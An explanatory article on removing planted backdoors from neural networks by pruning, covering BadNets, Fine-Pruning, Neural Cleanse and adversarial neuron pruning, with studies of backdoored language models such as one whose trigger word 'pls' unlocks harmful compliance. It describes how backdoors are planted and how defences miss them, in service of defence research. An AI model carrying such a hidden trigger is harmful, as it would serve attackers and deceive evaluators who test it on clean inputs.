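# Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) and the removal of learned behaviours from neural networks by pruning

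## What a backdoor is and what it means to prune a neuron

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) is a method for removing a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, from a neural network that someone else has trained. An attacker plants the backdoor during training, and it appears only when the input contains a chosen cue, called the trigger. Pruning means switching off parts of a network by setting their values to zero. Wu and Wang (2021) proposed ANP for image classifiers in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*. The idea of removing backdoors by pruning dates from 2018, and researchers have since applied it to language models, where they may also use it to remove a piece of knowledge or a skill.

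### A patch on a picture, a word in a prompt

Training a large network takes weeks of computing, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a finished model. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied what a dishonest trainer could return. Their first experiment used networks that read handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every ordinary image in the dataset. They added images with the pixel and a false label to the training data, and trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways of mislabelling one digit as another. On ordinary digits, the error rate was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a normally trained network. On digits with the pixel, the networks gave the attacker's label more than 99.9% of the time.

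They then moved on to traffic signs. The network classified stop signs with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on them as speed limit signs in 90.3% of cases. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

The buyer of such a network would normally test it on held-out images. None of those images has the trigger, so the test cannot expose the backdoor. In the traffic-sign case, average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but the buyer would have no clean network to compare with and so could not detect the drop.

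Wu and Wang's standard example is similar. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a 3×3 checkerboard in the corner as the trigger. The checkerboard makes the network classify almost any picture as a plane. "Plane" is the target label, the class that a backdoored classifier outputs when the trigger is present.

A language model has no fixed list of classes, and the planted behaviour can be nearly anything. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, trained roughly 800 backdoored language models for testing defences. In some of them the trigger is the word "pls". One such model declines to explain how to artificially inflate the popularity of online content, but starts to give advice when "pls" is added after the question. Among the OLMo-3-7B models, which have seven billion weights, the one with the strongest backdoor of this kind complied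 with 64% of harmful requests with the trigger and 1% without it. Other backdoors in the collection make the tone of an answer hostile, or make a safety filter pass a dangerous message.

### What a neuron computes, and what pruning does to it

A network is a stack of layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron takes in a list of numbers x, which is either the raw input or the output of the layer before, and puts out one number h:

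h = σ(w · x + b)

The weights w contain one number for each input. The product w · x multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, so a large positive weight makes the neuron respond to that input, and a negative weight means the input reduces its response. The bias b is a constant that shifts the sum, which sets how much input the neuron needs before it responds. The function σ is fixed and nonlinear. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

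Suppose a neuron has three inputs with weights (0.2, −0.4, 2) and a bias of −0.5. For the input (1, 0.5, 0), the sum is 0.2 − 0.2 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the output after ReLU is 0. If the third input rises to 1, the sum and the output are both 1.5. If the third input measures how much yellow square is in the picture, this neuron detects the trigger. It outputs 0 on ordinary images, and when the trigger appears, the next layer can use its output to push the prediction towards "speed limit".

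Pruning this neuron sets its three weights to zero, so its output is σ(b) for every picture, with or without the yellow square. Here that is σ(−0.5) = 0, but with a bias of 0.3 it would be 0.3. Later layers therefore receive a constant from a pruned neuron, though not always zero. The constant carries no information about the input and adds a fixed amount to each neuron downstream, as a small change in that neuron's own bias would. Wu and Wang prune this way, leaving the bias in place because removing it too could reduce accuracy further on ordinary images.

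Methods that search for neurons to prune often give each neuron a mask, a number m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights:

h = σ(m(w · x) + b)

A mask of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged and a mask of 0 prunes it. Values in between weaken the neuron without removing it, so an algorithm can adjust the masks in small steps and round some of them down to zero at the end.

In convolutional networks, the usual kind for images in this literature, a neuron is a channel, which is a small filter of weights that slides across the picture and computes the same sum at every position. The digit network of Gu and colleagues has 16 of these filters in its first layer, with 25 weights each, and they feed 32 larger filters in the second layer. Each second-layer filter has 25 weights for each first-layer channel, so pruning one first-layer channel zeroes 25 weights directly and leaves another 800 in the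 second layer with only a constant input.

Pruning can also zero a single weight, so that the neuron loses one of its inputs but still responds to the others. However, there are many more weights than neurons to choose from. ResNet-18, the network in most of Wu and Wang's experiments, has 4,810 neurons and 11 million weights. They argue that a few hundred images are enough to set masks for the neurons because there are so few neurons.

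An attention head is a larger unit than a neuron. Heads move information from one position in the text to another in a language model, and each has whole matrices of weights of its own. Pruning a head removes one of these routes for every input. Hughes and colleagues compared pruning different units on backdoors that switch off refusal. Removing half the attention heads cut the rate at which the trigger worked from about 21% to about 10%, and removing half the MLP layers (the blocks of ordinary neurons between the attention layers) cut it to about 7%. Both also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gives about 0.25. The unpruned models scored about 0.58 and the pruned ones 0.43 to 0.45, a loss of about two fifths of their margin over guessing. Zeroing half of all single weights cut the trigger's success to about 2%, but MMLU fell to about 0.30.

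Engineers usually prune a network to make it smaller or faster, so they look for parts they can remove without changing its behaviour. If the network has a backdoor, pruning that leaves its behaviour unchanged would also preserve the backdoor. Pruning to remove a behaviour instead targets parts whose removal changes that behaviour a lot and everything else very little. Any reduction in size is a by-product.

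### Two numbers for judging a defence

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. When an attack on a classifier has a single target label, researchers leave out images that already belong to that class, as Wu and Wang do and as the formula in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) requires. If the target label is "plane", for example, a triggered image of a plane that the network labels "plane" is classified correctly and shouldn't count as a successful attack. With ten classes of equal size, including such images would give an ASR of 10% even to a network that has no backdoor and classifies every image correctly.

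A hypothetical example shows why a defence must be judged on both numbers. The test set has 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, and the target label is "plane", so the ASR is measured on the 900 images from the other classes.

| Network | Clean images classified correctly | Clean accuracy | Triggered images called "plane" | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As delivered | 940 of 1,000 | 94% | 891 of 900 | 99% |
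| Too few neurons pruned | 935 of 1,000 | 93.5% | 405 of 900 | 45% |
| So many pruned that every answer is "cat" | 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 0 of 900 | 0% |
| The right neurons pruned | 925 of 1,000 | 92.5% | 9 of 900 | 1% |

A defence has to be judged on both ASR and clean accuracy, because the third network has the best ASR of the four but is useless, and leaving the backdoor in place gives the best clean accuracy. The last network gives 15 fewer correct answers per 1,000, but its trigger has almost stopped working. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, accordingly treats the drop in clean accuracy as the downside of a defence.

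ASR also has limitations. It counts only the attacker's target label, so the 891 triggered images that the last network no longer classifies as planes may still get some other wrong label. Language models often show the target behaviour even without the trigger, so removing a backdoor may not bring ASR to zero. The strongest refusal backdoor that Hughes and colleagues planted in Gemma-3-12B had an ASR of 79%, but the same model complied with 45% of harmful requests without any trigger. A low ASR also doesn't show whether the behaviour would return after a little more training, which later researchers checked with relearning tests.

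### What the defender has, and what is missing

Researchers can measure both numbers because they planted the backdoor themselves, but a real defender can usually measure only the first. In Wu and Wang's setting, the defender has downloaded a finished model from a third party and can read and change its weights. The defender also has a little clean data, meaning correctly labelled examples without the trigger. In the main experiments this is 500 images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The defender has no access to the training set, where the poisoned examples would be, and does not know the trigger. Without the trigger, the defender can't measure ASR and has to use clean images alone to decide which neurons to prune and when to stop.

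Other work makes different assumptions. Hughes and colleagues assume the defender knows which behaviour to worry about, such as a failure to refuse, but has no training data and no trustworthy version of the model for comparison. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) assumes the defender has the original model from which the suspect one was made. Results obtained under one set of assumptions may not hold when the defender knows or has less.

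Machine unlearning starts from a much better position. It means changing a trained model so that it loses particular data, knowledge or skills and keeps the rest. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, list privacy, copyright and safety among the reasons for wanting this. The examples of what the model should lose form the forget set, and the examples of what it should keep form the retain set. In principle the task has a perfect solution, which *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) calls exact unlearning: throw the model away and train a new one on the retain set only. For a large language model that is far too expensive, so most methods adjust the existing model. They typically minimise a sum of the form

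forget loss + λ · retain loss

where the first term falls as the model loses the forget set, the second falls as it does better on the retain set, and λ sets how much the second counts.

A simple case is *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Some of these authors make up the forget set, and a model trained on all 200 should end up as if it had never been trained on the forget set.

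Real knowledge has less clear boundaries. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, tried to make a model forget the Challenger disaster but keep other facts about the shuttle, as well as the depth of the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench that shares only the name. They point out that the forget set is finite, while the retain set is everything else the model has learned. Listing the facts to forget does not guarantee that they are removed, either. After one established method, trained on an older dataset, the model could give only 4% of the facts when asked directly, but it gave all of them when the questions were reversed, as in "Which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?"

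According to *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), unlearning methods require someone to first identify the unwanted knowledge and write it down as forget data. A backdoor defender has a small set of clean data, which is equivalent to a retain set, but no forget data. Pruning defences therefore need an indirect way to identify the neurons responsible for the backdoor. ANP looks for neurons that react strongly to small adversarial changes in their own weights.

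Any such sign is useful only if particular neurons are responsible for the backdoor. Gu and colleagues found evidence of such neurons in their traffic-sign network. Three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer were active if and only if the trigger was in the picture, and the trigger did not affect the other neurons in that layer. A backdoor like this is localised in a few components that do little else, so pruning them should do almost no harm to the network's other behaviour. But when the researchers looked at the network's filters, they found none dedicated to detecting the trigger, although they had found some in the digit network. They suspected that the traffic-sign network, which is larger, builds up its trigger detector over several layers.

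The evidence from language models is mixed. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features, and examined the 60 that contributed most to the planted answer. When the attacker had put false labels on the poisoned examples, about half of the 60 (27 to 35, depending on the trigger) were active mainly when the poisoned model processed the trigger. When the poisoned examples had kept their true labels, only 10 to 16 fitted that description, and 23 to 26 were also active on ordinary text. A feature can spread over many neurons, so these counts do not directly give the number of neurons to prune.

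The pruning experiments of Hughes and colleagues support this. Their refusal backdoors faded faster than general knowledge did, but their hostile-tone backdoors did not. With half the heads or MLP layers pruned, ASR fell from 46% to about 26% while MMLU dropped from 0.58 to about 0.44. With 90% pruned, ASR rose to between 61% and 81% in models that could no longer do better than guess on MMLU. This is what we would expect if the hostile behaviour were spread over many components that also serve other purposes. The question for each pruning method is therefore whether the unwanted behaviour sits in neurons that a defender can find and remove without harming the model's other abilities.

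## Pruning neurons that stay silent on clean data, 2018–2019

Gu and colleagues looked for neurons in their traffic-sign network that responded to the trigger. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't do this, but can run clean images through the network and note which neurons stay inactive.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) built a defence on this in *Fine-Pruning*. They reasoned that a network can learn a backdoor without losing accuracy only if it has spare capacity. The ordinary task leaves some neurons unused, and training on poisoned examples teaches a few of them to detect the trigger. The hypothesis was that these backdoor neurons are dormant (their output is zero) on clean inputs and active on triggered ones. Their face-recognition and speech networks showed the same pattern that Gu and colleagues had found.

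If the hypothesis holds exactly, these neurons output zero for every clean image. Pruning them then does not change the network's outputs on those images, because Liu and colleagues remove the whole channel, including its bias.

### How Fine-Pruning works

The method has four steps:

1. Run clean data through the network and record the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
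2. Prune the neuron with the lowest average and measure clean accuracy again.
3. Continue with the next lowest until clean accuracy falls below a threshold chosen in advance.
4. Fine-tune the pruned network on clean data, which means training it a little further from its existing weights, in small steps.

Liu and colleagues prune only the last convolutional layer because each neuron there affects the network's behaviour more than a neuron in an earlier layer does.

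Pruning has no effect at first, because the least active neurons respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs. It then reaches the neurons that respond only to the trigger, and ASR falls while clean accuracy holds. Eventually it reaches neurons that the ordinary task depends on, and clean accuracy drops. The defender can't see the fall in ASR, so they stop only at this point, assuming that the backdoor neurons are already gone.

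Liu and colleagues tested this on three backdoors. In a network that recognises 1,283 people, the trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses, and the network identified anyone wearing them as one chosen person. In a network that recognises spoken digits, a noise pattern made it answer with the next digit up. In a traffic-sign network, the trigger was a Post-it note, and the attack succeeded if the network chose any wrong class.

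| Task | Clean accuracy, before and after Fine-Pruning | ASR before | ASR, pruning only | ASR, fine-tuning only | ASR, Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 97.8%, 97.8% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 99.0%, 98.8% | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 84.9%, 87.3% | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

The traffic-sign figures use a different definition of ASR, which is one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered signs to accuracy on clean signs. An ASR of 28.8% therefore means the repaired network correctly classified about 62% of the signs with a Post-it, up from less than 1% before the repair.

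Pruning alone removed most of the backdoor's effect, but it lowered clean accuracy by about four percentage points. Liu and colleagues added fine-tuning partly to restore that accuracy and partly to counter attackers who might adapt to pruning. They found that such attackers can defeat pruning alone, but that fine-tuning afterwards still weakens their backdoors.

Fine-tuning without pruning is much less reliable. Training adjusts a weight according to how much a small change in it would alter the error. The weights of a dormant neuron don't affect the error on clean data, so fine-tuning on that data leaves them unchanged. This explanation fits the speech and traffic-sign results but not the face network, where fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor completely. Liu and colleagues do not explain the exception. The exception suggests that the neurons behind the sunglasses backdoor were partly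 active on ordinary faces, or that the backdoor also depended on other neurons that were active.

The procedure takes little compute. Ranking the neurons only requires running the network on clean data, and fine-tuning took a few minutes on high-end hardware, compared with several days to train a large network from scratch.

### Why low activity is a poor guide

Most dormant neurons have nothing to do with the backdoor. In the three networks, ASR did not fall sharply until Liu and colleagues had pruned between 68% and 82% of the layer. For the speech network, whose last convolutional layer has 256 channels, that range would be 174 to 210 channels. The ranking places many unused neurons ahead of the backdoor neurons, so the method is practical only because so many neurons are unused.

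A neuron that the network needs can also have a low average activation. For example, a channel that responds to only one rare road sign will have a low average over a set of mixed signs, and pruning it damages accuracy on that sign. This may be why, in *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), Fine-Pruning rapidly reduced the accuracy of a network that sorted German traffic signs into 43 classes.

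Other neurons contribute to both clean accuracy and the backdoor. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (2024) found such filters in a backdoored ResNet-18 by removing one filter at a time and measuring how much the error on clean images rose and how much the backdoor weakened. These filters are active on clean data, so a ranking by activity places them among the neurons to keep.

These problems became more visible as researchers tried other triggers. When Wu and Wang used Fine-Pruning as a baseline for ANP, it left an ASR of 0.3% for one attack and 65% for another. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, adapted Fine-Pruning to models that answer questions about pictures. They compared the weight changes from poisoned and clean training and found that the backdoor depended on a few directions of change,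 meaning patterns spread across a layer's weights. A backdoor stored this way need not have any neurons of its own, dormant or active. Subtracting those directions brought ASR to zero, while Fine-Pruning left at least 93% of the change along them, measured by its squared size.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Wang and colleagues tried to recover the missing trigger. Making a network classify pictures of stop signs, yield signs and speed limits all as one other class should normally require large changes to the images, but if that class is the backdoor's target label, a change the size of the trigger is enough. They therefore searched, for each class, for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign every image to that class.

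The search adjusts a pattern of colours Δ and an opacity a for each pixel, between 0 and 1. Adding the pattern to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − a) · x + a · Δ

so a pixel with a = 0 keeps its original colour and a pixel with a = 1 takes the pattern's colour. For a candidate class t, the search minimises

error of the network on x′ when the desired answer is t + λ · (sum of all opacities)

averaged over many clean images. The first term makes the pattern effective and the second keeps it small. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the pattern still moves more than 99% of the images into class t.

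This gives one candidate trigger per class, and a class whose candidate is unusually small is suspect. The defender takes the median size and the median distance from it, and multiplies that distance by 1.4826, a standard correction for normally distributed data. The defender then flags any class whose candidate is more than two of these units below the median. For example, if the median size is 100 pixels and the median distance is 20, a candidate of 15 pixels is 85 / (1.4826 × 20), or about 2.9, units below the median, so the defender treats its class as the probable target label.

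They tested six backdoored networks. Four had learned to respond to a white square from poisoned training data, as in the experiments of Gu and colleagues. The other two were face-recognition networks from an earlier study of the Trojan attack, which does not need the original training data. All six scored above 3, and clean versions of the same networks scored below 2. The method also wrongly flagged 23 classes in a network with 1,283 classes.

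### Pruning with the reconstructed trigger

The defender can now compare each neuron's output on clean images with and without the reconstructed trigger. Wang and colleagues rank neurons by this difference, prune those with the largest difference first, and stop when the reconstructed trigger no longer works. This check gives the defender a substitute for ASR that Fine-Pruning lacks.

They first pruned the second-to-last layer. In the network for German traffic signs, pruning 30% of the neurons reduced ASR to nearly zero and clean accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. They had expected to prune far fewer, since the top 1% of neurons were enough to activate the backdoor on their own. They attributed the difference to redundancy, because lower-ranked neurons can still carry the signal after the most responsive ones are gone. In a network for YouTube faces, whose second-to-last layer has only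 160 neurons, clean accuracy had fallen from 97.55% to 81.4% when ASR reached 1.6%.

Pruning the last convolutional layer worked much better. In all four networks with poisoned training data, pruning at most 8% of the neurons brought ASR below 1% and reduced clean accuracy by less than 0.8 percentage points. Fine-Pruning had to remove most of a layer, so comparing activations directly is a better way to find the neurons to prune when the reconstructed trigger is accurate.

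The reconstruction was not accurate for the Trojan networks. In one of them, the original trigger was a square of 3,481 pixels, but the search found a different pattern about a tenth of that size elsewhere in the image. Both patterns produced the target label but activated largely different neurons. Of the neurons in the top 1% for either pattern, only about 10% were in the top 1% for both, compared with 58% to 89% in the four other networks. After Wang and colleagues pruned 30% of the neurons, the reconstructed trigger worked on 10.1% of images, but the attacker's own trigger still worked on 87.3%. A defender who could test only the reconstructed trigger would have wrongly concluded that pruning had nearly removed the backdoor.

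Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the network by fine-tuning it, which they call unlearning. They took a tenth of the original training data (all of it for the smallest dataset), added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of those images, kept the correct labels, and trained the network for one pass. For comparison, they repeated the training with clean images only.

| Network | Clean accuracy, before and after repair with the trigger | ASR before | ASR, repair with the trigger | ASR, clean images only |
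|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.5%, 97.7% | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% |
| German traffic signs | 96.5%, 92.9% | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% |
| YouTube faces | 97.5%, 97.9% | 97.2% | 6.7% | 95.1% |
| Faces of 65 public figures | 95.7%, 97.4% | 97.0% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| Trojan, square trigger | 70.8%, 79.2% | 99.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% |
| Trojan, watermark trigger | 71.4%, 78.8% | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

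They concluded that fine-tuning was the best of their repairs. This was clearly true for the Trojan networks, but the case is weaker for the others. Pruning the last convolutional layer gave a lower ASR on both face networks and reduced accuracy less on the traffic signs. Fine-tuning works better with an imprecise trigger because training can change any weight that contributes to the wrong answer, whereas pruning can only remove neurons on the defender's list, in the layer the defender has picked.

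The results in the column for clean images also differ from those of Liu and colleagues, who removed the sunglasses backdoor by fine-tuning on clean faces alone. The same treatment left the white-square backdoor in Wang and colleagues' YouTube network almost intact. Both teams used the same collection of faces and the same network design, but their triggers differed. Liu and colleagues also trained until the network stopped improving, while Wang and colleagues made one pass through their data. It is unclear which difference mattered.

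### What the search assumes about the trigger

The search looks for a single small pattern that works at the same position on every image. On the German traffic signs, it could no longer distinguish the target label from the others when the trigger, a white square, was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture. When Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers for the same target label, one round of search and repair removed only one, and it took three rounds to bring the success rates of all nine below 5%.

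A small pattern can be effective without coming from a backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023), a study of poisoning attacks, reports that its search found a highly successful pattern for every class, including classes without a backdoor. For the "airplane" class of CIFAR-10, the pattern looked like an airplane. Pruning the neurons that respond to it would probably make the network worse at recognising real airplanes. The search can also settle on a poor solution and miss the simple patches it was designed to find.

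The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that methods of this kind worked well at first on simple triggers in image classifiers but have serious difficulty with triggers that combine several parts. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues write in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) that success in identifying fixed triggers led later attackers to prefer triggers that vary from image to image.

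Wu and Wang considered reconstruction infeasible for such triggers, so they designed ANP to work without it. They still assumed that backdoor neurons are dormant on clean images, but they did not rank neurons by activity.

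## How adversarial neuron pruning works, 2021

Wu and Wang measured how easily small changes to a network's neurons could make it fail on ordinary images. They borrowed the idea from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly in whatever way most increases the network's error, but they altered the neurons instead of the images. Networks with a backdoor failed more easily than networks without one, and ANP uses this fragility to find the neurons to prune.

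### Perturbing neurons instead of images

To perturb a neuron, Wu and Wang multiply its weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, where δ and ξ are small positive or negative numbers:

h = σ((1 + δ)(w · x) + (1 + ξ)b)

All the weights of a neuron share the same δ. If δ is 0.1, they all grow by 10%, so the neuron still responds to the same pattern, but more strongly. The perturbation budget, ε, limits the change in every neuron. If ε is 0.3, no weight or bias can change by more than 30% of its own size.

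An adversarial neuron perturbation is the set of changes within this budget that does the most damage on clean data. Finding it means solving this problem:

maximise L((1 + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) over all δ and ξ in [−ε, ε]ⁿ

Here n is the number of neurons, and δ and ξ are now lists with one entry per neuron. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each neuron's weights or bias by that neuron's factor. L is the loss on clean images, a measure of error that grows as the network gives the correct classes lower probability.

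Trying every combination is impossible, so Wu and Wang approximate the maximum with projected gradient descent, a standard way of making adversarial examples. The method calculates how a slight change in each δ and ξ would affect the loss, then moves them all a small step in the direction that raises it. It resets any value outside the allowed range to the nearest limit and repeats the process.

They applied this to three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10: one benign (without a backdoor), one with the checkerboard backdoor, and one with a backdoor whose trigger varies from image to image. Both backdoors had the target label "plane". Each search started from random values and took 300 steps of 0.001.

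A larger budget led to more errors in all three networks, but at any budget the backdoored networks made more errors than the benign one. The backdoored networks labelled most of the misclassified images "plane", while the benign network tended to choose other classes, such as "cat". None of these images contained a trigger, so the perturbation inside the network had activated the backdoor.

A simpler possible explanation was that the network predicted "plane" whenever something disturbed it, just because that label was the most common in its training data. To plant the checkerboard backdoor, Wu and Wang relabelled 5% of the images from the other classes as planes, which left 7,250 training images with the label "plane" and 4,750 with each other label.

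They therefore trained a second benign network on equally unbalanced data, replacing the mislabelled images with extra pictures of real planes. Its error rate under perturbation was almost the same as the first benign network's. They also tested a backdoor whose trigger, a pattern of stripes, appears only on training images of real planes, so the classes stay balanced. The network with this backdoor was again more fragile than the benign ones, and most of its errors were predictions of "plane". These results are good evidence that the fragility comes from the backdoor.

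In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) saw the same pattern while developing a method for detecting backdoored networks. As they increased the perturbation, their backdoored ResNet-18 assigned more images from every class to the target label, while a clean one made fewer errors and showed no significant shift towards that label. However, the results varied a lot when they repeated the search, and they suspected that the random starting values were the cause.

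Wu and Wang say that perturbing a benign neuron makes the network's errors spread evenly across all classes, while perturbing a backdoor neuron pushes them towards the target label. The benign network they tested doesn't quite fit this description, because its errors favoured particular classes. A defender therefore can't conclude that a network has a backdoor just because it favours one class when perturbed.

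### How a silent neuron can cause errors

Wu and Wang explain the fragility with Liu and colleagues' hypothesis that backdoor neurons are dormant on clean images. If such a neuron is close to activating, slightly larger weights or a slightly weaker negative bias can activate it without the trigger.

Suppose a clean image of a frog gives a backdoor neuron an incoming signal w · x of 0.5, and the neuron's bias is −0.5. The sum is 0, so the neuron outputs 0. With a budget of 0.4, the most harmful perturbation strengthens the weights by 40% (δ = 0.4) and weakens the bias by 40% (ξ = −0.4):

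1.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4

The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. If a perturbation raises a neuron's output by 0.4, and that neuron feeds the score for "plane" through a weight of 10, the score rises by 4. This may be enough to make the classifier label an image of a frog as a plane.

By comparison, an ordinary neuron that helps to recognise frogs might have an incoming signal of 2 and a bias of 0, so it normally outputs 2. The most harmful perturbation weakens its weights by 40% (δ = −0.4), which reduces its output by only 0.8, to 1.2. If its outgoing weight is 1, the score for "frog" falls by the same amount.

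The ordinary neuron's output changes by more than the backdoor neuron's (0.8 against 0.4), but the backdoor neuron does more damage because its outgoing weight is ten times as large. The larger weight is a plausible assumption for a backdoor that depends on a few neurons, since these have to outweigh all the evidence in the rest of the picture. It is less plausible for a backdoor spread over many neurons that each contribute a little.

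A small perturbation also can't activate every dormant neuron. If the incoming signal is positive and the bias is negative, a budget of 0.4 can make their sum positive only when the signal is more than 0.6/1.4, or about 43%, of the size of the bias. If both are negative, shrinking them brings the sum closer to zero but never above it. Such a neuron stays inactive unless changes in earlier layers alter the signal it receives. The explanation therefore works for backdoor neurons that clean images already bring fairly close to activating, and an attacker's neuron isn't necessarily one of these.

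### From fragile neurons to masks

ANP does not compute a sensitivity score for each neuron and prune the highest ones. Instead it gives every neuron a mask and searches for the masks with which the network does well on clean images, both when nothing disturbs it and under the worst perturbation:

minimise α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) over all masks m in [0, 1]ⁿ

where the maximum is again over all δ and ξ in [−ε, ε]ⁿ.

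The term L(m ⊙ w, b) is the clean loss, the masked network's error on clean images. Weakening a neuron that the ordinary task needs raises this loss. The maximum is the worst-case loss, the error on the same images after the most harmful perturbation of the masked network. It falls when the mask weakens a neuron whose perturbation would cause errors. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two losses. Wu and Wang use 0.2, so the worst-case loss counts four times as much.

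Minimizing the clean loss alone would not reveal the backdoor, because a dormant neuron has no effect on clean images and lowering its mask would not reduce that loss. When Wu and Wang set α to 1, which removes the worst-case loss, no mask ended up close to 0, whereas some masks fell to zero when they included the perturbation.

The perturbation δ is added to the mask, not multiplied by it, so even when a neuron's mask is 0, δ can restore its original weights to up to 40% of their strength. Lowering the mask doesn't change how much δ can alter it, but the change starts from a lower value. The table shows the effect on the two neurons in the example. "Perturbed" means with the most harmful δ and ξ for that neuron.

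| Mask | Backdoor neuron, clean image | Backdoor neuron, perturbed | Ordinary neuron, clean image | Ordinary neuron, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a mask of 0, the perturbed sum of the backdoor neuron is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.1, which ReLU turns into 0. Pruning this neuron removes its contribution to the worst-case loss and doesn't change the loss on the clean image. The ordinary neuron supports the correct answer, so lowering its mask increases both the clean loss and the worst-case loss, and minimising them moves the mask back towards 1.

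Pruning helps the defender when the trigger appears. If the trigger raises the backdoor neuron's incoming signal to 3, the unpruned neuron outputs 2.5 and adds 25 to the score for "plane". With a mask of 0, only the bias of −0.5 remains, so the neuron outputs 0. ANP never processes an image with the trigger, so it relies on the perturbation activating the same neurons as the trigger would.

### The algorithm

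For the 4,810 neurons of ResNet-18 there are 2 to the power of 4,810 combinations of pruned and unpruned neurons, far too many to search, so ANP optimises masks between 0 and 1 and rounds them at the end. With the default settings of Wu and Wang, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set every mask to 1, which leaves the network unpruned.
2. Take a batch of 128 clean images.
3. Draw a random δ and ξ for each neuron from the range between −0.4 and 0.4.
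4. Work out for each δ and ξ whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, move it by 0.4 in that direction, and cut it back to the nearest limit if it has left the range.
5. Keep this perturbation fixed and adjust the masks by one step that lowers the weighted sum of the clean loss and the worst-case loss. Cut any mask below 0 or above 1 back to that limit.
6. Return to step 2, for 2,000 rounds in total.
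7. Set masks below 0.2 to 0 and all others to 1.

An exact solution would require finding the worst perturbation for every set of masks that the search tries. ANP instead takes one step on the perturbation and one on the masks in each round, which takes much less computation but only roughly approximates the worst case. Because of the random start, a δ or ξ that always moves in the same direction uses three quarters of its budget on average.

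The random start also helps with dormant neurons. If a neuron's sum is below zero, its output stays at 0 after any slight change, so step 4 gives no direction for changing that neuron's δ and ξ. In the example the sum is exactly 0, and random values of δ and ξ push it above zero in about half of the 2,000 rounds. The neuron then affects the loss, and step 4 can raise δ and lower ξ to activate it further.

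In the printed algorithm, the line that should limit ξ to its range has δ in place of ξ, so the biases would receive the same perturbation as the weights. This is evidently a mistake, because an equal change to both would leave the backdoor neuron in the example with an output of 1.4 × 0.5 − 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.

The final threshold has to be above zero. In the example, the mask stops falling at 0.2 because the perturbation can no longer activate the neuron, so a rule that pruned only neurons with a mask of exactly 0 could miss it. Wu and Wang used a threshold on the mask rather than pruning a fixed share of neurons because the right share depends on the network. Their ResNet-18 needed about 5% of its neurons pruned before ASR became low, while MobileNet-V2, a more compact network, lost a lot of clean accuracy when more than 5% were pruned. Thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5 worked for all four network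 designs they tried. Their released code saves the masks to a file before pruning, so a defender can compare several thresholds without repeating the optimisation.

After rounding, every surviving neuron has its original weights again, even one whose mask had dropped to 0.5. ANP does no fine-tuning, unlike Fine-Pruning, and it selects neurons from all layers, not just the last convolutional one.

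### Biases and batch normalisation

A pruned neuron keeps its bias because this protects clean accuracy. The neuron may therefore still send a constant to the next layer, but Wu and Wang note that an engineer can still shrink the network by adding this constant to that layer's biases and deleting the neuron.

Batch normalisation requires a change to the method. In networks such as ResNet-18, a normalisation step often comes between a neuron's weighted sum and its ReLU. It takes the sum s, subtracts the mean of that neuron's sums over the current batch of images, and divides by their spread. It then applies two trained numbers, a scale γ and a shift β:

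γ · (s − mean) / spread + β

This step can cancel the perturbation. If a neuron's weights and bias grow by 40%, then s, the mean and the spread also grow by 40%, and the fraction stays the same. A change to the bias alone also cancels out, because it shifts s and the mean equally. ANP would then find no sensitive neurons, whether or not the network had a backdoor.

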